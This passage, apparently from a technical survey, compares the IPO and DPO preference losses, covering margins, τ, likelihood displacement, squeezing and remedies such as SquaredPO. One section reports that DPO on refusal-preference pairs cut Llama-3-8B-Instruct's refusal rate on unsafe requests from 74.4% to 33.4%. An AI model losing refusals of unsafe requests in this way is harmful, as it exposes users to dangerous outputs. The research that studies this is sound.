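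The IPO result agrees with the formula. The win rates are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so IPO's optimum gives the fourth answer 78% of the probability and the first 12%. The DPO result is harder to explain. If every pair counts equally, DPO's optimum should also favour the fourth answer, and at τ = 0.1 should give it more than 99.9%. This is because the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts as many wins for each answer as the data contain, and an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same opponents, so the scores follow the order of the win rates. Uneven weighting of the pairs, or training that stopped far from the optimum, could explain the difference, but Azar and colleagues give no separate training details for this run.

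With equal weighting and a uniform reference, the two losses rank answers in the same order but differ in how far apart they place them. At τ = 0.1, the favourite answer gets 78% of the probability under IPO and nearly all of it under DPO. This could be because IPO is bounded, or only because IPO changes the model less at the same τ.

### IPO and DPO at matched strength

For two answers A and B that are equally common in μ, with a share p of people preferring A, the margins at the optimum are

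IPO: h = (p − 0.5) / τ

DPO: h = log(p / (1 − p)) / τ

The IPO formula follows from the loss. The target for h is 1/(2τ) for a share p of the labels and −1/(2τ) for the rest, and the squared error is smallest when h equals the target averaged over all the labels.

Near an even split, the log-odds are about four times p − 0.5, so DPO's margin is about four times IPO's at the same τ. With an even reference and τ = 0.1, a 60:40 preference gives A a probability of 98.3% under DPO and 73.1% under IPO. The comparison is fairer when IPO's τ is a quarter of DPO's. The table shows the probability of B, the less popular answer, for two pairs of τ values matched this way. The figures are calculated from the two formulas with an even reference, not taken from a published experiment.

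| People who prefer A | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.25 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 23.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 12.3% | 1 in 9 × 10^19 | 1 in 330 million |
| 100% | 0 | 11.9% | 0 | 1 in 490 million |

When the preference is 60:40, DPO and IPO give almost identical results at both strengths. They differ when the preference is nearly unanimous, but the difference is visible only at the weaker setting, τ = 0.25, where IPO still gives B about one time in eight even when nobody prefers it. At τ = 0.025, B is so rare with either method that no user would ever see it.

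Keeping B at 12% is good in some cases and bad in others, and the loss contains nothing to distinguish them. The bound keeps a good answer available if A and B are two names for a cat and the label is unanimous only because one person was asked, but it also keeps B available if B is a wrong sum or a dangerous instruction.

Azar and colleagues designed IPO for pairs of answers that have only one label. If people are evenly split between A and B but the only label favours A, DPO's best fit gives A a probability of 100%. IPO gives A a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. IPO's bound therefore prevents an accidental label from eliminating B, but keeping B at 25% or above requires a τ of at least 0.46, several times larger than the usual 0.1.

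### One target for strong and weak preferences

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that IPO sets the same target for every pair, however strong the preference. At the target, the margin h satisfies τh = 1/2. DPO would reach that margin only if 62% of people preferred the chosen answer, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. Compared with DPO at the same τ and with known preferences, IPO therefore exaggerates preferences weaker than 62:38 and understates stronger ones. Exaggerating weak preferences is more troubling for diversity, because a varied model should keep both answers when people like them almost equally.

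The objection holds for each label, but not for the average target over a pair's labels. At τ = 0.1, the average target margin is 1 if 60 of 100 labels favour A, and 3 if 80 do. IPO therefore responds to the strength of a preference whenever the data contain several labels for a pair, or the model treats similar pairs alike. If each pair has one label and the model memorises each one, the strength is missing from the data, and DPO cannot recover it either.

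Rho proposes to estimate the strength of each preference with a separate reward model and reweight the DPO loss accordingly. The weights lower the target margin for obvious preferences and raise it for subtle ones, on the grounds that subtle pairs contain more information. Raising the margin for subtle preferences would make answers less varied, because it would turn a 55:45 preference into a more lopsided policy than DPO does.

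Hu and colleagues raise a related problem with uniform regularisation, which affects DPO, IPO and any other loss that depends on the data only through the same kind of comparison with the reference. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if the reference already matches people's preferences on some prompts and is far from them on others, any such loss that improves the policy on the second group makes the policy worse on the first. Because both groups share a single τ, training that improves the answers to one prompt can make the model lose a good spread of answers to another.

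### Ranking and the reference model

Reaching the target margin also does not guarantee that the model gives the chosen answer more often than the rejected one, because the margin measures change from the reference model. At τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5, which multiplies the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by 148. If the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times more probable, the trained model still makes it 6.7 times more probable, even though the IPO loss for that pair is zero. A difference in length alone can make one answer 1,000 times more probable than the other.

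Like IPO, any method that stays close to a reference can leave a pair of answers in the wrong order. DPO at τ = 1, fitted to a 60:40 preference, multiplies the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's by only 1.5, which would leave the same pair in the wrong order. Lowering τ puts more pairs in the right order but also concentrates more probability on the preferred answers. Even when a model orders two strings wrongly, it may still order the opinions they express correctly.

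### What τ means when software averages over tokens

The derivation of IPO uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens. Some training code divides this sum by the number of tokens to put long and short answers on the same scale. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a length-normalised version of DPO this way and warns that its margins are not comparable with those in analyses of IPO. In that work, a reported margin of 7 at τ = 0.5 means a difference of 14 in log-probability per token.

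The same change to IPO would make its target apply per token. At τ = 0.1, the average log-ratio per token would have to move by 5. For two answers of 100 tokens, the margin for the whole answer would then change by 500, the same as in ordinary IPO at τ = 0.001. The loss would still be bounded, but the bound would allow a ratio of e^500 between two answers, so the calculations above for τ = 0.1 would not apply.

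Switching from DPO to IPO can take one line in a configuration file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows this for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, where IPO is an option of the DPO trainer. The guide's example sets the regularisation strength to 0.1, the usual value for DPO. An engineer who switches the loss but keeps that value also changes the strength of training. If the code uses whole answers for both losses, IPO is about four times weaker than DPO on close preferences, but if it averages over tokens for IPO only, IPO can be far stronger. A difference in diversity between two such runs could therefore come from the change in strength rather than from the bound.

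### IPO and DPO on language models

Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison of the two losses, with the same models, data, optimiser and code for each method. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on preference pairs that the models had generated from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on the test problems. Both losses used a regularisation strength of 0.1 and, as written in the paper, whole-answer log-probabilities.

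The main experiment compared DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. IPO solved 52.4% of the problems and DPO 49.8%. The difference had a p-value of 0.061, above the threshold of 0.0026 that Li set to account for the many comparisons. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains.

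For IPO, this conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The standard deviations and five seeds imply a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about zero to five points in IPO's favour. Failing a strict test for improvement is not evidence that two methods are equal. After finding a bug that fed the data in the same order regardless of the seed, Li repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter runs for five methods with three seeds each, and IPO again came out ahead. At 7 billion parameters, with an economical form of training that updates a small set of added weights, the order was reversed:

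| Model size | DPO accuracy | IPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion (three corrected seeds) | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 81.4% |

On three general benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 59.24% with DPO and 59.26% with IPO. These results don't show whether IPO preserves diversity, because Li used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives one answer per question. IPO's accuracy varied less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points against 2.27 for DPO, but consistency between training runs doesn't directly bear on how varied any one model's answers are.

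Using the same strength of 0.1 for both losses is also a weak basis for comparing them, because DPO's results depend heavily on its settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates that the best DPO configuration has an 84.5% chance of beating the worst in a pairwise comparison, while DPO's gain over the same model before preference training is equivalent to a 73.3% chance. Tuning can therefore matter more than the decision to use DPO, and good settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or datasets. A fair test of whether the bound prevents concentration would tune both losses, compare models at the same KL divergence from the reference, and draw many answers to each prompt.

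Other comparisons also measure quality. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested IPO and three other alternatives on two Amazon review-writing tasks and found no consistent improvement over DPO. Its scores, such as ROUGE-L and METEOR, measure overlap with a reference text. Rho used IPO as a baseline for a 7-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. Rho's new method beat its strongest competitor, a version of DPO that adjusts τ for each batch, by about 5% in net win rate at standard temperatures and by 11.3% when sampling was more random. A good win rate at high temperature shows that a model's less probable answers are still good, but it doesn't show that they differ from one another.

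Yuan did not train with IPO, but the results suggest where a bound would need to be. The study followed a 4-billion-parameter model as its per-token margin, multiplied by τ, grew to about 7. Accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points, mostly while the scaled margin was between 1 and 3. Accuracy at extracting fields from financial filings barely changed. IPO's target in these units is always 0.5, which is below the range where most of that loss occurred. A bounded loss might therefore have stopped the margin's growth in time, though a limit of 3 or more would have been too late for the sorting task and made no difference to the extraction task.

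## The view that the course of training decides where probability goes

The DPO and IPO losses constrain only the margin between the two answers in a pair, so training can make both less likely while other answers become more likely. On this view, how a network learns determines which answers gain probability, and therefore whether its answers become less varied.

### How both answers can become less likely

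Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each have a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. The ratio between them rises from 1 to 50, a log margin of 3.9. At τ = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 and the IPO loss from 25 to 1.2, even though the model now gives the chosen answer half as often. The pair's lost probability, 0.149 in total, has moved to other answers.

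Azar and colleagues give an example in an appendix with three answers and data that compare only two of them, which leaves infinitely many optimal policies. If the only label favours a over b and the reference is uniform, the IPO loss at τ = 0.1 is at its minimum whenever a is 148 times as probable as b. All three of these policies qualify:

| | First policy | Second policy | Third policy |
|---|---|---|---|
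| a | 99.3% | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| b | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.007% |
| c | 0% | 33.3% | 99.0% |

The loss is the same for all three, so the training process determines where a run ends. If training adjusts the three logits directly, each step raises a's logit, lowers b's by the same amount and leaves c's unchanged. The run ends with 91.8% of the probability on a, 0.6% on b and 7.5% on c. A language model's logits depend on shared parameters, so a step that separates a's logit from b's can also change c's.

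Some researchers think DPO must lower the probability of the chosen answers, but experiments with selected subsets of preference data show that this probability sometimes rises. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the fall is inevitable. The average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from the reference equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. If the chosen answers resemble draws from the reference, as they may after supervised fine-tuning on those same answers, their average log-probability falls whenever the policy changes. But a dataset contains a finite selection of answers, and a network can raise the probability of those particular strings.

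### Displacement between similar answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. They call the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

Earlier work had attributed the fall in the chosen answer's probability to limited model capacity, large datasets, answers with many tokens, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a case without most of these complications. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned three models to give the chosen one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt in each run. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training,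 averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of Yes and No |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah and variants of No |
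| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never and variants of Sure |

The variants differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, so Llama's answer may have kept the same meaning even though Yes lost nearly all its probability. When the two answers in the pair were similar, such as No and Never, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability.

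This happens because of how a model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a vector, called a hidden state, and every token has its own vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so the remaining direction may be only weakly aligned with the vector for "No".

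For example, suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, with Never at (−2, 1), No at (−1, 1) and Yes at (1, 1). No minus Never is (1, 0). Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction lowers Never's logit by 2, lowers No's by 1 and raises Yes's by 1. If the model started with 60% on No and 20% on each of the others, it ends with 28% on No, 3% on Never and 69% on Yes. The margin of No over Never has grown by 1, as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers Yes. Real training also changes the token vectors, which raises No's logit, so displacement occurs only when moving the hidden state has the stronger effect.

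For longer answers, the hidden states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S_chosen · S_rejected − ‖S_chosen‖²

Each S is the sum of the model's hidden states before each token of the corresponding answer. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation treats hidden states as freely adjustable and describes the change at only one moment of training, so the prediction needs an experimental test.

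They tested it by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with scores ranging from the lowest to the highest in the dataset. In all three models, the chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely, which contradicts the claim that their probability always falls. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the result.

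The most worrying case involved training models to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself, marked refusals as preferred over other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. A competing goal of helpfulness cannot explain these drops, because the training had none.

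### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the loss of probability by looking at the push against the rejected answer. Consider a single token and a gradient step of size η that lowers the rejected token's log-probability. The step changes the logits as follows:

- the rejected token's logit falls by η(1 − π_rejected)
- every other token's logit rises by η times that token's own probability

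The logit of the most probable remaining token therefore rises the most. Because probabilities must add up to one, less probable tokens can lose probability even though their logits rose. The next table shows the effect of a step of η = 1 on a distribution over four tokens, first with D as the rejected token and then with A.

| | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
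| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering D's probability frees only 0.8 percentage points, yet A gains 9.0 because B and C also lose probability. Lowering A's probability instead spreads it over the other three. Ren and Sutherland call the first pattern the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that the rejected token's probability falls and that of the most probable other token rises. The effect tends to be worse when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected token is already unlikely.

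Both conditions are common in DPO. A fine-tuned model often has peaked distributions, and a dataset written by people or by other models contains many answers that the trained model would rarely give. DPO weakens its push only slowly as the margin grows. At τ = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the push still has 54% of its initial strength, although the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 22,000-fold. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that process images and text. There, squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative" and the automatic weakening is often too small to suppress the push.

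To see where the probability goes, Ren and Sutherland trained language models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. Under DPO, nearly all these log-probabilities eventually fell. They fell more slowly for rephrasings of the chosen answer than for rephrasings of the rejected answer, which suggests that the model had learned something general about the preference.

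At each position in the chosen answer, the model has a most probable next token given the answer's earlier tokens. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. For comparison, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. The rise in the top tokens' total is direct evidence of sharpening at individual positions. However, the top tokens may not form a sensible answer together, because each is predicted from the chosen answer's text rather than from the preceding top tokens.

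### Where the two explanations part

Razin and colleagues object that squeezing can't explain displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing occurs, which has one-token answers and a hidden state that training doesn't change. In that setting, DPO lowers the rejected token's probability and raises the chosen token's with equal weight, so the two effects on every other logit cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by η, the rejected token's falls by the same amount, and the other logits stay the same.

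If C is chosen and D is rejected in the four-token example, a step of η = 1 raises C from 4% to 10.2% and lowers A from 80% to 75.3%. The chosen token's probability can never fall in this setting, because no other logit rises as much. Razin and colleagues conclude that an explanation of displacement must include changes in the hidden states.

The cancellation works because the model predicts both tokens from the same context. Longer answers soon diverge, so the pull then acts after the chosen answer's words and the push after the rejected answer's words, and the two no longer cancel at each position. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated in this case, and their general equation includes a term for how strongly learning in one context affects another. The proof by Razin and colleagues therefore rules out squeezing as the cause of displacement in the simple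 setting, but not in full answers. Ren and Sutherland describe the two papers' conclusions as compatible.

On-policy sampling, which draws the answers in each pair from the model being trained, is a better way to tell the explanations apart. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that on-policy sampling reduces squeezing because the model already considers its own rejected answers fairly likely. But the refusal experiment also used the model's own answers, and displacement was severe. Similar answers can apparently cause displacement even where squeezing should be weak. The squeezing explanation does predict more clearly which tokens gain probability. Razin and colleagues say that for answers of many tokens, it is hard to characterise what gains probability or whether the displacement will be benign.

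Ren and Sutherland also tested a remedy for squeezing. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable. During DPO, other answers then lost probability more slowly, and the top-token total rose more slowly. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred this model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned only on the chosen answers.

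| Epochs of DPO | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The result supports the idea that rejected answers do less damage when the model gives them higher probability, though the measured benefit of the remedy varies considerably between judges.

Lowering the probability of rejected answers may help a model as well as harm it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The first part mainly drives progress on examples like those in training. The second affects unfamiliar examples later in training and may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning, so removing it altogether could make DPO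 less useful.

### A different penalty: SquaredPO

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) connects displacement to the objective. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a worse version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the answers in the dataset. The derivation uses the penalty's slope only at the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss is the same whether or not the penalty covers other answers.

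Under the worse objective, moving probability to an unrecorded answer costs nothing. Let t be a recorded answer's probability divided by its reference probability, r its reward, and r_out the highest reward among unrecorded answers. At the optimum, if unrecorded answers keep some probability, the marginal benefit of both must be equal:

r − τ(log t + 1) = r_out, so t = exp((r − r_out)/τ − 1)

If the rewards are equal, t is 1/e, and the recorded answer keeps 37% of its reference probability. If its reward is 0.1 lower and τ is 0.1, it keeps 14%. With only two recorded answers per prompt, some unrecorded answer will usually be at least as good. This shows that a policy can minimise the DPO loss and still show displacement, but it doesn't show that training will reach such a policy.

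The term log t + 1 is the slope of t log t, the function that defines the KL penalty. That function is lowest at t = 1/e, which is why the penalty rewards a fall in recorded answers when it leaves out all the others. Pipano and colleagues replace it with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1. Their loss, SquaredPO, is

−log σ(τ · log(t_chosen)/t_chosen − τ · log(t_rejected)/t_rejected)

SquaredPO amounts to DPO with a separate regularisation strength, τ/t, for each answer. If the chosen answer falls to half its reference probability, its regularisation strength doubles, which pushes its probability back up more strongly. The chosen answer can still lose probability to an unrecorded answer with a higher reward. Pipano and colleagues prove that a minimum at t = 1 or higher is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

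In the first experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for four epochs on a dataset of Reddit summaries. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that had become less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability in every later epoch. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%. In a second experiment, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% under DPO and 1.64% under SquaredPO. These percentages don't show how many chosen answers became less likely in the first epoch. On the Reddit data, chosen answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and without the most extreme losses.

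The quality of the DPO model's summaries also declined with longer training. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the original model's. The comparison also included χPO, a variant whose penalty is lowest at t = 0.57.

| Epochs | Win rate, SquaredPO | Win rate, χPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

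SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it barely improved on the original model. Part of its stability may come from changing the model less. All the methods used a regularisation strength of 0.01, which restrains SquaredPO much more than DPO. With the chosen answer unchanged, SquaredPO reaches a loss of 0.01 when the rejected answer falls to 1% of its reference probability, a margin of 4.6, while DPO needs a margin of 460. Pipano and colleagues chose the setting because it is standard for DPO and did not tune it for SquaredPO, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new penalty's shape from that of its greater strength.

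After one epoch, DPO and SquaredPO scored nearly the same on two general chat benchmarks (29.6% and 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2, 7.925 and 7.924 on MT-Bench). The new SquaredPO loss therefore seems to reduce quality very little in a short run, and its advantage appears when DPO is trained for too long.

### Holding up the chosen answer

Other remedies add something to the loss that depends on the chosen answer's own probability. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference:

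loss = −log σ(τ · [h − λ · max(0, log(π_ref(chosen)/π(chosen)))])

In the earlier example, the chosen answer falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the margin is 3.9. With λ = 10, the penalty is 6.9 and the adjusted margin is −3.0, so the loss is higher than before training. The penalty disappears once the chosen answer is back at its reference probability. In a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), ordinary DPO drove the probabilities of both answers towards zero, while DPO-Positive lowered only the rejected answer's probability and kept the chosen answer's level.

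A simpler method adds −log π(chosen), the loss from supervised fine-tuning, to the DPO loss. This term keeps pushing the chosen answer's probability up even after it has passed its value under the reference model. In the same toy experiment, *Rethinking DPO* found that this combination avoided the fall in the chosen answer's probability. It also prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, but training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

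*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded DPO, which limits how much the model can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. Beyond that limit, the model can reduce the loss further only by making the chosen answer more likely. In the toy experiment, Bounded DPO also avoided the fall in the chosen answer's probability. Cal-DPO adds a target for each answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, so the loss penalizes the two falling together. The "calibration" in its name refers to the scale of these relative log-probabilities, which act as implied rewards, and not to whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

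None of these additions directly protects variety, so a model can avoid displacement and still end up with fewer good answers. DPO-Positive keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling, but it does not constrain how probability is spread over answers outside the dataset. The supervised term can even reduce variety, because for a prompt with one chosen answer, it is lowest when that answer has all the probability.

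### How far IPO's target limits displacement

DPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart even after they are well separated. IPO's finite target removes that pressure, but it doesn't control how the model reaches the target margin. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5, and a model meets it exactly if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 10. The chosen answer would then have 0.7% of its original probability.

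In the example with No, Never and Yes, the result depends heavily on τ. If only the hidden state moves, IPO at τ = 1 stops at a margin of 0.5, with No down from 60% to 47% and Yes up from 20% to 43%. At τ = 0.1, it continues until Yes has 99.99%. Strong regularisation limits this shift towards Yes, but at the usual setting the bound on the margin is too loose to help.

Razin and colleagues' theory covers any loss that depends on a pair of answers only through the difference in their log-probabilities, including IPO. They also found similar results when they replaced DPO with IPO in the one-token experiments and in the tests of the CHES score. Ren and Sutherland group IPO with DPO in their account of squeezing because both combine upward pressure on one answer's probability with downward pressure on the other's. IPO's finite target may shorten the process, but these results give no reason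 to expect that it prevents displacement.

### Whether displacement narrows the output

The squeezing account predicts narrower output, because the most likely answer gains probability at the expense of nearly all others. The account based on similar answers makes no general prediction about diversity. In that account, the model's representations of the preferred and rejected answers determine where probability moves. It may move to one dominant answer, to several that were previously rare, or to different spellings of the same word.

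The same fall in the chosen answer's probability can reduce or increase diversity. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers start with probability 0.10 each, a third answer has the remaining 0.80, and training again frees 0.149. If the third answer gets all of it, the effective number of answers drops from 1.9 to 1.2. If ten answers that previously had almost no probability share it equally, the effective number rises to 2.6. The chosen and rejected answers end with the same probabilities in both cases, so we can't tell which has happened from the margin or the size of the displacement.

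Ren and Sutherland found that the top-token total rises, which suggests narrowing, at least with off-policy data. But this total measures concentration along the text of recorded answers, and a model that is more certain of each next word could still produce varied ideas if its first few words differ between samples. In the one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues, some models began with 98% or 99% of their probability on the chosen token. Their entropy was close to zero, so a large displacement had to raise it at first, even if another token later gained most of the probability.

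Entropy over strings would also count Llama's variants of Yes as different answers, and it could stay the same when OLMo moves from No to Yes. Measuring the effect on diversity requires samples from the model before and after training, grouped by meaning, as well as the probabilities of the recorded answers.

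## The view that sampling and repeated rounds decide

Preference data cover only the answers that someone compared, and in many training pipelines those answers come from an earlier version of the same model. Chen and colleagues treat IPO as a map from people's preferences, the distribution of sampled answers and the reference policy to a trained policy. On this view, the loss of variety depends on which answers people compared and on what happens when each trained model supplies the data and the reference policy for the next round. Their theorems assume that every round reaches its exact optimum, so they leave out effects of the learning process, such as displacement.

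### Why the choice of compared answers matters

IPO's optimum depends on win rates against the sampling distribution μ, so it can change with μ even if nobody's preferences do.

Suppose the grey cat has three possible names: Ash, Smoke and Dustbin. Of the people asked, 75% prefer Ash to Smoke, 90% prefer Smoke to Dustbin, and 96.4% prefer Ash to Dustbin. These figures fit the Bradley-Terry model, with odds of 3, 9 and 27. Comparisons with Dustbin barely separate Ash from Smoke, because both nearly always win, and Ash's win rate is only 6.4 percentage points higher. Against Ash or Smoke, the difference is 25 points, if a name compared with itself counts as winning half the time.

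The table shows the optimum for a uniform reference. In the first column, 80% of the sampled answers are Dustbin, 10% Ash and 10% Smoke. In the third column, 80% are Ash, 15% Smoke and 5% Dustbin. The DPO column uses τ = 0.4 because DPO acts about four times as strongly as IPO on close preferences.

| | IPO, τ = 0.1, mostly Dustbin | IPO, τ = 0.1, equal shares | IPO, τ = 0.1, mostly Ash | DPO, τ = 0.4, any sampling |
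|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73.0% | 86.4% | 91.1% | 93.9% |
| Smoke | 26.5% | 13.2% | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Dustbin | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Effective number of answers | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO gives the same policy for every μ because it works with log-odds. Ash's log-odds of winning exceed Smoke's by log 3 against every opponent, so it doesn't matter which opponents the data contain. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact fit is necessary. Without it, DPO finds the closest Bradley-Terry fit, and μ determines which errors count most.

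For example, suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two percentages imply that 69% should prefer A to C. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO at τ = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 58. If nearly all are between A and C, it multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 7.6. Collecting more comparisons from the same source would not change either result.

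Sampling can change which answer IPO ranks first. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51:49, while B beats C by 99:1. With equal sampling, B has a win rate of 66% and A of 51%, so IPO favours B even though a majority prefers A to B. If nearly all the sampled answers are A, IPO favours A. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution μ always ranks the majority winner (the answer that beats every other one head to head) first, although for any given set of preferences with such a winner, some μ does.

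### When better answers dominate the data

In the table, moving from equal sampling to mostly Ash raised the ratio of Ash to Smoke from 6.6 to 11. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling better answers more often widens such a gap under three conditions:

- The preferences are strongly transitive. This means that the answers have a ranking, and a preference between two answers is at least as strong as any preference between either of them and an answer ranked in between.
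- The change in sampling favours higher ranks throughout, so that no answer gains more probability than one ranked above it.
- The difference in win rate between the two answers is concentrated on highly ranked opponents. Its average over the top m opponents must be at least its average over all of them, for every m.

Every Bradley-Terry model meets the first condition, but whether the third holds depends on the pair. It holds for Ash and Smoke, whose differences against Ash, Smoke and Dustbin are 25, 25 and 6.4 points, but not for Smoke and Dustbin, whose differences are 21, 40 and 40 points. The ratio of Smoke to Dustbin falls from 29 to 12 when the sampling shifts to Ash. With data full of good answers, the good answers are separated from one another, but the difference between mediocre and bad ones is blurred.

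Entropy can therefore rise or fall. At τ = 0.1, the shift towards Ash lowers the effective number of answers from 1.5 to 1.4. At τ = 1, it raises the number slightly, from 2.93 to 2.94, because Dustbin's gain outweighs the wider gap between the top answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that the third condition is realistic when a few good answers are clearly better than many poor ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 answers are good and that every good answer beats every poor one at least 99.3% of the time. Their result then covers any two good answers where people prefer one to the other at least 53.3% of the time. These pairs matter most for open-ended prompts, since a reader would want variety among the good answers and wouldn't miss the poor ones.

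### What repetition adds

In practice, developers often train in rounds. The current model generates answers, people or another model label them, and the labels train the next model. Some developers also update the reference as they go. Chen and colleagues describe this process with three parameters:

- α is how far the reference follows the current model. At α = 0 the original reference stays in place, and at α = 1 each round uses the latest model as its reference.
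- λ is the share of sampled answers that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.
- τ is the regularisation strength within each round.

If w_t(y) is the win rate of y against the answers sampled in round t, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w_t(y)/τ)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the process settles, π_{t+1} equals π_t, and solving for the policy gives

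π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y) / ((1−α)τ))

This is the one-round optimum with τ replaced by (1−α)τ. A reference that moves 90% of the way to the model therefore weakens the regularisation tenfold. At α = 1 the regularisation sets no limit on the total change, because every round adds another w/τ to the log-probabilities. If the data come from a fixed source, ten such rounds at τ = 1 have the same effect as one round at τ = 0.1.

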